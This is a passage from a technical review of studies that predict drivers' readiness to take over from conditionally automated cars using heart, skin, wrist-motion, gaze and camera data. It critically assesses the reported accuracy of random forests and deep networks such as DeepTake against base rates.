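These errors apply to two-minute windows, but a predictor may have only a few seconds of data. At 74 beats a minute, two minutes contain about 148 beats, so missing one lowers the average rate by only half a beat a minute, compared with 15 beats a minute in the five-interval example. Each window was also twice as long as a task, so every result for phone use or steering included some of another activity.

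The Galaxy Watch's heart rate readings were off by about 3 to 5 beats a minute. The larger problem was that the researchers could not get the intervals between beats from the watch, so they could not use it to calculate heart rate variability. A carmaker that wanted to use RMSSD would need the watch's manufacturer to provide access to those intervals, however good the sensor was.

Independent checks during driving are rare. Sheem and colleagues cite one by Costantini and colleagues, who compared heart rate variability from a wrist sensor with ECG values in stressful driving scenarios and found what Sheem's team calls acceptable agreement. Results outside driving are mixed. Topol cites a test of rings, a wristband and a watch on 13 healthy adults, in which variability correlated with ECG values at 0.88 to 0.97, and a study of more than 900 adults that found poor agreement across many chronic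 diseases. Sheem's 15 volunteers averaged 25 years old and were all of East Asian descent, and the team notes that the sensor still needs testing on darker skin. Many people who will have to take over from an automated car are older and less healthy than those volunteers.

(Some watches now display a daily "readiness" score. That score summarises recovery and general health, and has nothing to do with readiness to take over a car.)

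### What changes around a takeover request

*Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (Du, Yang and Zhou, 2020) reports one of the larger experiments on the subject. In a fixed-base simulator at the University of Michigan, 102 students aged 18 to 38 each took over eight times. Before each request, the student spent about 90 seconds on an n-back memory task on a tablet, either the 1-back or the harder 2-back. There were either no oncoming vehicles or 15 per kilometre, and the time budget was either 4 or 7 seconds. The pulse sensor was on an ear lobe and the skin conductance electrodes were on a foot, which left both hands free. After losses to motion sickness and equipment faults, 683 takeovers remained.

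| Condition | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| Harder memory task | Lower heart rate variability, narrower gaze, less time looking at the road | No significant effect |
| Heavy oncoming traffic | No significant effect | Heart rate rose in more of the takeovers |
| 4 seconds instead of 7 | No significant effect | Stronger skin conductance response, fewer blinks |

The middle column matters most for prediction because it covers what a car could measure before it issues a takeover request. The harder task lowered heart rate variability, but after adjusting for differences between drivers, task difficulty accounted for only about 1% of the remaining variation, compared with 16% for gaze. In this experiment, which was designed to vary mental load, eye tracking therefore gave a much clearer indication of that load than heart rate variability did.

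Skin conductance peaked about 5 seconds after the request and differed between the two time budgets from the 5th second to about the 9th. Heart rate responded more slowly, and none of the three conditions significantly affected how much it changed. Du and colleagues then sorted the takeovers by heart rate, which rose by at least 2 beats a minute in 43% of them, fell by at least 2 in 26% and stayed about the same in 31%. A rise was more common in heavy traffic, but only from 12 seconds after the request until about the 27th second. The time budgets were 4 and 7 seconds, so the hazard had already passed by then.

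Du and colleagues interpret the rises in heart rate in heavy traffic as a sign that drivers were shutting out an overwhelming amount of information. They rely on a 1960s theory that links a faster heart rate with rejecting the surroundings and a slower one with taking them in. Ordinary alarm, or the extra work of steering near oncoming cars, would also explain the rises, and the heart data cannot show which explanation is right.

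### From a group difference to a prediction

Heart rate rose in 164 of 341 takeovers in heavy traffic (48%) and in 129 of 342 in light traffic (38%), a statistically significant difference. But guessing "heavy traffic" whenever heart rate rose, and "light traffic" otherwise, would have been right in only 377 of the 683 cases (55%), barely better than chance. With enough takeovers, a tiny average difference becomes significant, but a larger sample doesn't reduce the overlap between the two groups. A significant result of this kind is therefore of little use for a car that has to assess one driver.

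In *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested how accurately the signals predict takeover performance. They combined data from the 102-driver experiment and a similar one on 40 students, which gave them 828 takeovers by 129 drivers after exclusions. They labelled a takeover "bad" if it ended in a collision or if one of three driving measures, such as reaction time or peak acceleration, was more than two standard deviations worse than average. Under this definition, 109 takeovers were bad and 719 were good.

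The best of six methods was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether the average heart rate is above 85. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of takeovers, and the forest's prediction is the one most of its trees make. The 37 inputs were measures of heart rate, skin conductance and gaze from the seconds before the request, along with the traffic, the time budget and whether the driver would have to change lanes. Du and colleagues tested the forest only on drivers whose data they had not used to train it.

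With a 3-second window, the forest was 84.3% accurate. A model that always predicted "good" would have been 86.8% accurate, because the base rate of bad takeovers was only 13.2%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Du and colleagues trained the forest on equal numbers of good and bad takeovers so that it wouldn't miss the rare bad ones, and this lowers its overall accuracy.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a better guide. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it detects. F1 is low if either of them is low. The forest's F1 score was 64.0%, with a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 63.9%. These figures are compatible with 84.3% accuracy only if they are averages over good and bad takeovers. On that assumption, they imply that the forest detected about 40 of the 109 bad takeovers and raised about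 60 false alarms.

So roughly 40% of the forest's alarms were correct, three times the base rate. It was better than chance at predicting which takeovers would go badly, but it missed nearly two-thirds of them, which is a lot for a safety system.

### How much of that comes from the heart

Du and colleagues retrained the forest on parts of the data:

| Data given to the model | Accuracy | F1 score |
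|---|---|---|
| Traffic, time budget and type of manoeuvre | 75.8% | 61.1% |
| Gaze, heart and skin | 77.0% | 56.3% |
| Gaze plus the driving situation | 81.8% | 61.5% |
| Everything | 84.3% | 64.0% |

Three facts about the situation gave a better F1 score than all the driver measurements combined. Adding heart and skin data to the gaze and situation data raised both scores by 2.5 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant, but Du and colleagues added the heart and skin data at the same time and never tested the heart data without the skin data.

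They also ranked the 37 inputs by shuffling the values of one at a time and measuring how much worse the forest became. Three measures of skin conductance came first. The average interval between heartbeats came tenth and average heart rate eleventh. That probably understates the heart's importance, because those two inputs contain almost the same information, so the forest can still use one when the other is shuffled. But the three skin measures overlap too, so skin conductance may be further ahead than it looks.

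The 3-second window makes the heart's contribution harder to interpret. It holds only two or three intervals between heartbeats, which can show whether a driver's heart is fast or slow, but hardly whether its rate has changed. Some people have a resting rate of 55 beats per minute and others 85, so without the driver's own baseline, a model can't distinguish a calm person whose heart is normally fast from an agitated person whose heart is normally slow. Meteier and colleagues therefore recorded each driver for five minutes at the outset and gave their models both the raw values and the change from that baseline.

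Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*, also found that models adapted to the individual driver had great potential. They did the study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Their 32 participants, with an average age of 26, played Tetris in a simulator until the car signaled them to take over. A random forest again gave the best predictions, and skin conductance again ranked first, followed by heart rate. This supports the Michigan ranking, but the studies aren't fully independent because four researchers worked on both. Neither ranking shows how much worse the predictions would be without a heart sensor.

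The two studies differ on how much of the recording to use. Han and colleagues' forest did best with 11 seconds and nearly as well with anything from 9 to 14. Du and colleagues tried every length from 1 to 30 seconds and recommended 3, but 6, 11 and 13 to 16 seconds were about as accurate. Using the same length for every signal is probably a poor compromise, since pupils react within about a second and the heart takes much longer.

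Alrefaie's results are consistent with this. In a statistical model of response time that included both heart rate and pupil size, heart rate had a significant effect when averaged over 60 seconds but not over 30, while pupil size had one over 30 seconds but not over 60. This fits what is known about the two signals. But Alrefaie searched for the window that worked best, and trying more windows makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

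Alrefaie's thesis also reports the best scores of any of these studies. Alrefaie sorted takeovers into low, medium and high risk by how sharply the car's speed changed, and a random forest predicted the risk group with an F1 score of 0.96. The best score for predicting classes of response time was 0.93. These predictions combined heart rate with pupil size and eye movements, so they don't show how well heart rate alone predicts either outcome.

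The small sample is a better reason for caution. Thirty-three drivers made three takeovers each, giving at most 99, and only four fell into the high-risk group. Three of those ended in an accident, and in the fourth the driver stopped for six seconds before changing lanes. Alrefaie generated 794 candidate inputs and used a search algorithm to find a useful combination. With so many candidates and so few takeovers, some combinations will fit by luck. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Average heart rate was higher in the riskier groups, but in a second analysis, which took account of the task and pupil size, a higher heart rate was associated with smaller changes in speed.

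### Workload is not takeover performance

Heart activity seems more useful for measuring mental workload. In Meteier and colleagues' experiment with takeover requests for a deer and other obstacles, half of the 90 participants counted backwards aloud in twos from 3,645 while the car drove, and the other half only watched the road. A random forest using only the ECG identified which group a person belonged to with 89% accuracy, compared with 73% using only skin conductance and 50% by guessing.

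That result depended on 20 minutes of data per person. With 30-second windows, even the best combination of heart, breathing and skin signals reached only 84%. The models may also have detected some speech rather than effort, since counting aloud changes breathing, which affects the heart's rhythm. They predicted only whether someone was counting, not how that person would handle the deer.

The link from workload to the takeover itself seems weak. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, examined it with 42 drivers aged 23 to 53, who each took over 21 times in a simulator, with a time budget of 10 seconds for each takeover. The researchers recorded heart, breathing, skin and eye signals over the two minutes before each request, and asked drivers to rate their workload and their trust in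 the car. They then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly one variable relates to another, both directly and through other variables.

Across 812 takeovers, none of the body signals had a significant direct link with takeover time or quality. Heart rate variability was related to takeover time only through workload. Lower variability went with higher workload (−0.101), and higher workload went with slower takeovers (0.202). Multiplying the two numbers gives an indirect effect of about −0.02. If takeover times had a standard deviation of one second, a driver whose variability was one standard deviation below average would take over about 0.02 seconds later. The final model excluded average heart rate, which fitted too poorly with the other heart measures.

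This result does not rule out a useful prediction. Wang and colleagues looked for straight-line relationships, and a random forest can find combinations that such a model misses, such as a fast heart rate that matters only when the driver is looking away from the road. Their tasks were also purely mental and left the eyes free. But the result suggests that heart data adds so little because each step from pulse to workload to driving loses most of the information from the step before.

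None of these studies isolates what heart rate adds to gaze and context. A study could easily measure this by training the same model with and without heart data and comparing the results on drivers not used in training. The closest available figure is Du and colleagues' gain of 2.5 percentage points, but that came from heart rate and skin conductance together, and how much each contributed is unknown. The gain might be smaller with a watch, because their sensor was on the ear lobe, where steering moves it less than it would at the wrist.

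## Measuring hand movement and testing what it predicts

Arm movements ruined many of the pulse readings in the Ljubljana experiments, but they are also useful data. Before a takeover request, a driver's hands can show what the driver is doing, such as typing on a phone or unscrewing a bottle. They can also show how far the driver is from holding the steering wheel, which limits how soon the driver can use it.

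Reaching for the wheel is already part of the takeover. A model that uses data from the reach is detecting a takeover that has begun, so its score will overstate how well it predicts takeovers before they start.

### What each sensor can detect

Many smartwatches contain an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that records acceleration and rotation. Xie, Li and Xu (2020), in *Recognition of driving distraction using driver's motion and deep learning*, point out that a wrist IMU requires no changes to the car and moves with the driver between cars. It also works in the dark. But it registers movement rather than position, so a motionless hand holding a phone may be hard to distinguish from one resting on a knee.

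A watch also measures only one arm. In *Recognition of Manual Driving Distraction Through Deep-Learning and Wearable Sensing*, Li, Xie and colleagues put the IMU on the right wrist because every task in their experiment used the right hand. A driver who wears a watch on the left wrist and texts with the right hand could appear to be doing nothing.

Other sensors are in the steering system. A torque sensor measures the twisting force on the wheel, and Xie and colleagues note that driver assistance systems already use it to detect when drivers let go. It can miss a hand that rests on the rim without pushing. A capacitive wheel detects even a light touch, because skin near the electrodes in the rim causes an electrical change. Neither sensor shows what a free hand is doing or how far it is from the wheel, so a driver with one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other can produce the same reading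 as a driver who is watching the road.

Cars use these readings to prompt the driver. The simulated car in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* displayed messages modelled on Volkswagen's, including an instruction to touch the steering wheel, which a driver can do without looking up.

Cameras can locate both hands and recognise what they are holding. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its view, can also show how far each hand is from the wheel. Cameras dominate research on detecting distraction, according to the review *Visual Dominance and Emerging Multimodal Approaches in Distracted Driving Detection* (2025). *Driver State and Behavior Detection Through Smart Wearables* (Tavakoli, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) lists problems with using cameras, including poor light, shadows, the need for several cameras to cover the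 cabin and drivers' dislike of being filmed.

Muscle sensors detect the electrical activity of contracting muscles through electrodes on the skin. On the forearm, they can register a tight grip even when the wrist is still, but not what the hand is gripping. Sharp, Shaikh and colleagues combined forearm muscle signals with an IMU to distinguish left turns, right turns and no turn in *Predicting Human Takeover Actions in Autonomous Driving Using Bioanalytical Sensors*. Their network was right 79% of the time on validation data, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common actions. But participants were already making the turns when the sensors recorded them, so this accuracy doesn't show whether the network can tell if a driver is ready to act.

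Gloves could cover the whole hand. *Triboelectric sensor gloves for real-time behavior identification and takeover time adjustment* (Lu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pair that identifies the driver's activity so that the car can adjust how much time it allows for a takeover. Drivers would have to be willing to wear them.

### Turning wrist movement into a task label

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, 20 people drove in a fixed-base simulator with an IMU on the right wrist that took 100 readings a second. A recorded voice told them when to make a phone call, text, drink, use a touchscreen or move a marker pen from the passenger seat to a cup holder. The researchers trained a network to label the raw signal using data from 15 people, then tested it on the other five.

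The acceleration signal first needs calibration. Software calculates the wrist's speed by adding up its acceleration over time, so a small constant error in acceleration causes a growing error in speed. An error of 0.05 metres per second squared becomes an error of 0.5 metres per second after ten seconds. That alone would exceed the threshold of 0.4 metres per second that Xie and colleagues used to detect a possible task. They therefore averaged the readings from the first half-second of each ten-second window and subtracted that average from every reading in the window.

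Gravity is harder to remove from a watch's signal, because an accelerometer registers gravity along with movement. If the wrist tilts by 10 degrees, gravity adds about 1.7 metres per second squared to the reading along an axis that was level. Software can use the rotation readings to track the tilt and correct for it. In a moving car, the watch also registers braking, bends and potholes, which are absent in a fixed-base simulator. Software could subtract the car's motion using a second IMU attached to the car.

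The next step is to cut the signal into windows. Tavakoli and colleagues used one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. Their smartwatches took about ten readings a second, so each window held only about ten values for each direction of movement. Short windows suit a glance at the mirrors, which lasted about a second in their data. But phone use lasted 22 seconds on average, and one second of it may contain no movement.

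Tavakoli and colleagues calculated summary features of each window, such as the mean, standard deviation and largest value, and gave them to a random forest classifier. Li and colleagues used a convolutional network, which slides short rows of numbers called kernels along the signal. At each position, it multiplies each number in the kernel by the reading beneath it and adds the products. The kernel −1, 0, 1 turns the readings 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 3 into 1, 3, 2, 0, so the output is largest where the signal rises fastest. The network learns its kernels from examples, so researchers don't have to guess which features matter.

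Finally, the classifier scores each possible task and picks the one with the highest score. Li and colleagues' network, which had five tasks and ordinary driving as its options, correctly classified 87% of 654 movements by four people whose data it had not been trained on. It misclassified 20 of 112 phone calls as touchscreen use and 14 of 109 stretches of ordinary driving as a task. The second error rate would produce many false alarms on a long journey.

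Li and colleagues had picked out the start and end of each movement by hand, which a car can't do. Xie and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing their network on hand-cut recordings and then on windows that their speed threshold selected automatically:

| Task | F1 score, cut by hand | F1 score, cut automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Texting | 0.99 | 0.78 |
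| Drinking | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Touchscreen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Moving the marker | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The system missed touchscreen use most often because the hand moves slowly towards the screen and may never cross the threshold. It also raised false alarms for texting and moving the marker. One participant turned the steering wheel so fast that the system treated the turns as possible tasks, and the network mostly labelled them as one of these two tasks.

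A bigger obstacle for takeover research is that the participants were driving manually. Each task began with a hand leaving the wheel, and Li and colleagues classified only the movement between the wheel and the object. In a Level 3 car, the driver's hand may have left the wheel twenty minutes before the takeover request. A system trained on these movements would have to store the last one it detected, or be trained to recognise the small movements of someone who is already scrolling.

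Tavakoli and colleagues recorded 15 people's everyday driving and used data from whole activities, not only their beginnings. Their random forest distinguished eight activities with an F1 score of 91%, or 95% after the researchers generated extra training examples of the rarer ones. Five of its ten most useful features came from the accelerometer. These scores are less impressive than they look because the researchers do not report testing the forest on new drivers. One of the eight activities was checking the mirrors and sides, which doesn't require the hands. To recognize it, the forest must have relied on accompanying body movements or on something else that differed between the recordings.

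Identifying the driver's task is only an intermediate step towards predicting takeover readiness. Sheem and colleagues' smartwatch system, for example, recognises tasks from the wrist and also predicts takeovers.

### A wearable sensor outside the simulator

Dogan, Bogosyan and Acarman (2022), in *Evaluation of Takeover Time Performance of Drivers in Partially Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a wearable sensor on 18 drivers aged 24 to 65 as they took over control of a prototype electric car on a real road. The wearable measured skin conductance, and the researchers also recorded the car's speed and its motor current, which reflects how hard the motor is working. The wearable did not measure hand movement, so the results do not show how well a wrist IMU would perform.

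The researchers searched these data for unusual moments using the local outlier factor, which compares how tightly readings cluster around a given reading with how tightly they cluster around its neighbours. A typical reading scores about 1. If the neighbours' surroundings are ten times as dense, the reading scores about 10 and is marked as an outlier. The method doesn't need examples labelled "ready" and "not ready", but an outlier in skin conductance could come from a pothole as easily as from an unprepared driver.

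The experiment compared takeover request times of 0, 2, 4 and 6 seconds. Unlike a longer time budget, a longer request time did not leave more room before the hazard. The doctoral thesis *Human factor based advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) design for electric vehicle* (2022) reports that control changed suddenly at 0 seconds, while the car was still far from the hazard, and close to the hazard at 6 seconds. It also reports that most drivers had smooth transitions at 2 and 4 seconds, and that experienced drivers preferred 4. Dogan and Acarman (2024), in *Assessment of Driver Situation for Control Authority Transition from Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, also report that 2 and 4 seconds were usually best and that 6 seconds was not best for any driver.

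The researchers propose using these results to personalise the timing for each driver. That seems reasonable, but they judged smoothness from skin conductance and motor current during the transition and the manual driving afterwards. They therefore showed which timing had suited a driver, but not whether the driver was ready before a particular request.

In later work with 38 drivers, *Driving confidence detection by machine learning classification and local outlier factor validation* (Dogan, Estrada and Acarman, 2025) added an IMU and a force sensor. The IMU was part of the car's equipment, not worn on the driver's wrist. The IMU readings in *BATON* (2026), a dataset of real driving, likewise come from the recording device, not the driver's wrist. The classifier in the 2025 study detected the driver's confidence, not takeover performance, and reached 92% accuracy with all the sensors and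 100% with motor current alone.

Those scores are partly circular. In the thesis, each sensor's labels came from that sensor's own data, and drivers counted as "risky" or "normal" depending on how far their readings were from an expert's. A classifier given the same readings can largely recover the labels.

### Rating how ready a driver looks

*Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) used cameras to estimate driver readiness in real automated driving. Deo and Trivedi believed it was the first study of its kind. They recorded 11 drivers in a Tesla Model S on Californian freeways. They call the car conditionally automated, but its drivers had to monitor the system, which makes it Level 2. The drivers watched the road, talked to a passenger, drank, operated the central screen, or used a phone or tablet.

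Provoking emergency takeovers on a freeway would have been dangerous, so the researchers asked five people who knew Tesla's system to judge readiness from video. The raters scored each two-second segment from 1 (low) to 5 (high). All five scored 20 of the 260 half-minute clips, and two of them scored each of the rest.

Some raters were much stricter than others. One rarely gave more than a 3, while another mostly gave scores from 3 to 5. Deo and Trivedi corrected for this by replacing each rater's scores with the scores at the same percentiles of everyone's scores. On the clips that all five had rated, this raised the agreement between individual raters from 0.42 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average of the five raters' scores was more reliable, at 0.87. They called this average the Observable Readiness Index.

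The researchers then trained a network to estimate the index from the previous two seconds of data. For each video frame, other networks had already identified where the driver was looking, where the hands were, what they held and how far they were from the wheel. The test clips came from six drivers, three of whom did not appear in the training data.

| Data given to the network | Average error on the five-point scale |
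|---|---|
| Feet | 1.00 |
| Body posture | 0.82 |
| Gaze | 0.58 |
| Hands | 0.57 |
| Gaze and hands | 0.46 |
| All four | 0.45 |

Hands were as useful as gaze for predicting the ratings, and combining the two reduced the error by about a fifth compared with either alone. Adding posture and feet hardly improved the predictions. Holding a phone or tablet was a particularly strong sign of a low rating.

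The way the ratings were made may partly explain the hands' share. The raters watched video of the driver's body and feet, not the close-up face video that the network used for gaze. In a view of the whole upper body, a phone in the hand is easier to notice than a brief eye movement. If the raters relied heavily on hands, a network trained to imitate them would too. The study didn't measure any takeovers, so it can't show whether drivers who looked ready would have performed better.

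### Combining head, hands and posture

Rezaei and Azarmi's *Driver-Net* also learns from observers' judgements, but uses three cameras in a simulator at the University of Leeds. One films the driver's head, one films the hands over the shoulder and one films the body from the side. The side camera also helps locate the hands when a large or tall driver blocks the view over the shoulder. The researchers recorded 30 drivers and selected 540 moments, each filmed by all three cameras, giving 1,620 videos.

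One part of the system extracts the driver's head angle, hand positions and posture, while another processes the video directly. In the main test, the system was 69.3% accurate using only hand position, 71.1% using only posture and 43.2% using only head angle. Combining the three raised accuracy to 86.9%, and adding the direct video processing raised it to 95.1%.

The first four figures are poor if the published counts are correct. The experts labelled 654 of the 1,620 videos "ready", but about 613 of those were in the training set, leaving about 41 among the 398 test videos. Always answering "not ready" would therefore have been right about 90% of the time. Hand position may contain useful information, but a score of 69.3% is not evidence that it does.

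In a second, more convincing test, Rezaei and Azarmi divided the entire dataset into five parts and tested the full system on each part after training it on the other four. Its accuracy averaged 95.4%, compared with about 60% for always giving the same answer. The paper's summary reports 95.8% accuracy, but that figure matches the precision in this test. The researchers did not repeat the test with hand data alone, so how much the hand data contributed to the better result is unknown.

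The experts judged the last frame of each clip, about two seconds after the takeover request, and *Driver-Net* used the 1.6 seconds of video leading up to that frame. Its input therefore began roughly 0.4 seconds after the request, when some drivers would already have been putting down a phone or reaching for the wheel. The system could help a car check that a driver is responding, but its score doesn't show how well it would predict a response before it starts.

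### Reaching the wheel and understanding the road

Hand data are best suited to estimating how soon a driver can reach the controls. A hand 40 centimetres from the wheel, moving at an average of 0.5 metres per second, arrives in 0.8 seconds. Putting something down first takes longer. In the pooled studies, holding a device delayed takeovers by about a second more than a hands-free visual task did. That second is a rough estimate of the delay caused by having full hands, and a car could allow for it without measuring the driver's state of mind.

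Two clips from Deo and Trivedi's study show why hands are a poor guide to attention. In one, a driver held a water bottle for 20 seconds while watching the road. The network that used only hand data rated this driver as less ready than the human raters did. In the other, a driver glanced at the central screen, and the same network missed the drop in readiness because it was not visible in the driver's hands. Gaze data corrected both errors.

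Even gaze tracking measures only where a driver is looking, not what the driver has understood. In Kuehn and colleagues' study, distracted drivers had their hands on the wheel several seconds before they checked a mirror and the speedometer, and a wheel sensor could not have detected that delay.

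## Training deep networks on the signals

Pulse, hands and gaze each show part of a driver's condition, so researchers often record several signals and train a deep network to combine them. A deep network is a calculation done in layers, each working on the results of the previous one, with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match known examples. Like a random forest, a network can find combinations that nobody thought to test. It can also pick up accidental patterns, which is a serious risk when an experiment includes only a few hundred takeovers.

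### From raw signals to one window

Before training, researchers have to put all the signals on a common timeline. In the smartwatch experiment by Sheem and colleagues, the wrist device took 100 readings a second and the simulator produced 30, so the researchers filled in the simulator data to match. For continuous values such as speed, they used linear interpolation, which gives 10.1 metres per second at the moment halfway between readings of 10.0 and 10.2. For values that switch, such as automation on or off, they repeated the last reading.

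If the watch's clock is even half a second behind, a window that should end at the takeover request will also contain the first half-second after it, when the driver may already be reaching for the wheel. Sheem and colleagues used a wired connection and kept their streams aligned to within a millisecond. A watch that sends its data over Bluetooth would probably have larger timing errors.

The next step is to cut a window from the recording. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2021) considered windows of 2 and 18 seconds for *DeepTake* and chose the 10 seconds before each takeover request. Gu, Weng and colleagues (2024) also chose 10 seconds for *EmoTake*, their camera-based system.

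Researchers then clean the signals. Sheem and colleagues filtered the pulse signal to keep only frequencies between 0.5 and 3 cycles per second, which correspond to 30 to 180 heartbeats a minute. This removes slow drift and fast electrical noise, but it can't remove the effect of a thumb scrolling once or twice a second, because that falls in the same range as the heartbeat.

Finally, the inputs need a common scale, since otherwise a signal with large numbers can dominate training merely because of its units. Scaling can also remove differences between people:

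normalised value = (reading − driver's own average) ÷ driver's own standard deviation

A pulse of 75 beats a minute has a normalised value of +3, which is very high, for a driver who averages 60 with a standard deviation of 5, but −2 for one who averages 85 with the same standard deviation. Normalising this way requires a baseline recording of each driver before the car can predict anything. Neither Pakdamanian's team nor Sheem's describes normalising by driver, although both systems use heart signals.

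### DeepTake, an early network with heart data

Pakdamanian and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 and excluded three whose data had too many missing readings. The participants sat at a simple simulator with a 30-inch monitor. They talked to the experimenter, used their own phones, read articles on a tablet or did arithmetic while the car drove along a four-lane rural highway. Each person went through 45 takeover situations in about an hour, giving 765 in total for the remaining 17 participants.

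In 18 of the 45 situations, the car correctly issued a takeover request about 140 metres before an obstacle. In another 18 it issued a false alarm, and in the remaining nine it failed to warn of an obstacle. Pakdamanian and colleagues describe the car as Level 3, but they told participants to stay attentive and take responsibility for safety at all times, a requirement closer to Level 2.

A sensor on the left hand or arm recorded pulse and skin conductance, and glasses tracked the eyes. The team reduced each 10-second window to a short list of features:

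- gaze position, pupil size and three measures of where and how long the eyes rested
- SDNN, RMSSD and the share of successive heartbeat intervals that differed by more than 50 milliseconds
- the number and height of skin conductance peaks
- gender, self-rated workload and self-rated stress
- the task the driver was doing
- the car's speed, pedal and steering positions, distances to the lane edges and distance to the hazard

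The heart measures are an odd choice because all three describe variability, which is hard to measure reliably in 10 seconds, and average heart rate is missing. The driver's task is easier to supply in an experiment than in a car, because the experimenters knew what each participant was doing.

The network is small, with three hidden layers of 23, 14 and 8 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, then passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The last layer produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. During training, the software adjusts the weights slightly to increase the probability the network gives to the correct class. If each listed feature is one input, the network has about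 1,000 adjustable numbers, more than the number of takeover situations.

Pakdamanian and colleagues trained separate versions of the network to predict takeover intention, time and quality. Intention means whether the driver pressed two buttons on the wheel to take over before reaching the obstacle. Takeover time runs from the request to that button press, not to the first steering or braking input, and has three classes: under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1, and over 6.1. Quality depends on how far the car moved sideways. One to two lane widths (3.5 to 7 metres) counts as high quality, 7 to 10 metres as medium, and less than one lane width as low, because the car hasn't cleared the obstacle.

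They compared the network with six other methods:

| Method | Intention | Takeover time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTake | 96% | 93% | 83% |
| Regularized greedy forest | 92% | 73% | 82% |
| AdaBoost | 88% | 64% | 42% |
| Logistic regression | 77% | 47% | 65% |
| Gradient boosting | 76% | 47% | 60% |
| Random forest | 75% | 44% | 53% |
| Naive Bayes | 71% | 36% | 41% |

The network beat the regularized greedy forest, a more elaborate method related to the random forest, by 20 percentage points in accuracy on takeover time but by only one on takeover quality. Its accuracy on takeover time fell to 77% with five classes instead of three.

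The size of the gap on takeover time is hard to explain. Random forests gave the best predictions in both the Michigan and the AAA Foundation studies, yet here one scored 44%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing evenly among three classes. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the six other methods received only the features that two selection procedures agreed on. That might explain some of the difference, but dropping inputs that a selection procedure had judged unhelpful seems unlikely to explain all 49 points.

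The false alarms complicate the other two targets. Ignoring a false alarm is sensible, so a model can predict "intention" partly by detecting whether there is a hazard. Pakdamanian and colleagues withheld the type of alarm from the network for this reason, but they included the distance to the hazard, which can't be measured when there is no hazard. They don't report how often drivers took over, so the 96% can't be compared with a base rate. A driver who takes over after a false alarm and calmly stays in the lane would fall into the lowest quality class if the same rule applied.

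Some of the printed input values are also hard to reconcile with the team's statement that it used nothing recorded after the request. The request came about 140 metres from the hazard, but the printed distances range from 98 to 131 metres. The steering angles reach 180 degrees, which is extreme for an automated car on a highway. The request point may have varied, but if some windows ran past it, the network had data from takeovers that were already under way.

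Pakdamanian and colleagues describe their data split in two ways. The first is a random split, with 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation (deciding when to stop training) and 15% for testing. The second is ten-fold cross-validation, which trains the network ten times and holds out a different tenth of the data each time, with each driver's data kept in a single group. Only the second method tests the network on drivers it wasn't trained on, and it isn't clear which method produced the main scores. They also generated artificial examples of the rarer classes by blending similar real ones, but they don't say whether they did this before or after setting the test data aside.

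Pakdamanian and colleagues ran no experiment with the heart data removed. In a separate statistical analysis, they found that the driver's task, the sequence of eye fixations and the car's speed were significantly related to takeover time and quality, but they report no such result for the heart data.

### Networks that keep track of time

DeepTake's inputs are summaries of the readings, so apart from a few eye measures they contain little information about the order of events. A driver who looked up at the start of the window and one who looked up at the end can produce the same average. Other networks take the readings in sequence.

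A recurrent network processes one reading at a time and updates a memory of the earlier ones. In a very simple version, the new memory might be 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest reading. After 50 readings, or half a second at 100 readings a second, an event would keep only 0.5% of its original influence. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) deals with this by learning when to keep, update or erase what it has stored. Deo and Trivedi used one to estimate how ready Tesla drivers looked.

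Temporal convolution slides kernels along the signal, as the wrist-movement networks do, but uses only present and past readings. A typical design skips readings so that small kernels can cover a long period. Its first layer uses neighbouring readings, the second uses every second one, the third every fourth, and so on. With kernels of three numbers, nine layers cover 1,023 readings, or about 10 seconds at 100 readings a second.

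Attention lets a network draw directly on the most relevant moments or signals. The network compares a query, which represents the information needed, with a key for each candidate, which represents what that candidate contains. Each comparison gives a relevance score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Suppose three earlier moments have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and wrist movements of 10, 20 and 30 on some scale. The weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network carries forward 14.2 rather than the plain average of 20, because the first moment counts most. A transformer is a network built mainly on attention.

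Wang and colleagues tried several of these designs on the ViE-Take camera data, which is a useful check on how much the architecture matters:

| Network | Readiness (two classes) | Reaction time (three) | Quality (five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images, no order | 67.5% | 54.8% | 42.1% |
| LSTM | 77.4% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| LSTM with attention | 77.4% | 65.1% | 45.3% |
| Transformer | 79.8% | 52.4% | 48.1% |

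Keeping track of order in the signals improved readiness predictions by 10 percentage points but hardly affected the other targets. Adding attention then improved reaction time predictions by 9 points. The transformer was best on two targets and worst on the third. The dataset has only 252 takeovers, so one percentage point is at most two or three takeovers and the smaller differences mean little. A newer type of network isn't automatically better with so little training data.

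### MUST, a network for a smartwatch

Sheem and colleagues wanted to predict takeovers without glasses, electrodes or cameras. Their system, MUST, uses pulse and motion data from the right wrist, along with data from the car, a survey taken before the drive and information about the scenario. Calling it a smartwatch system is therefore slightly misleading. The team's comparison with other models lists only the wearable sensors.

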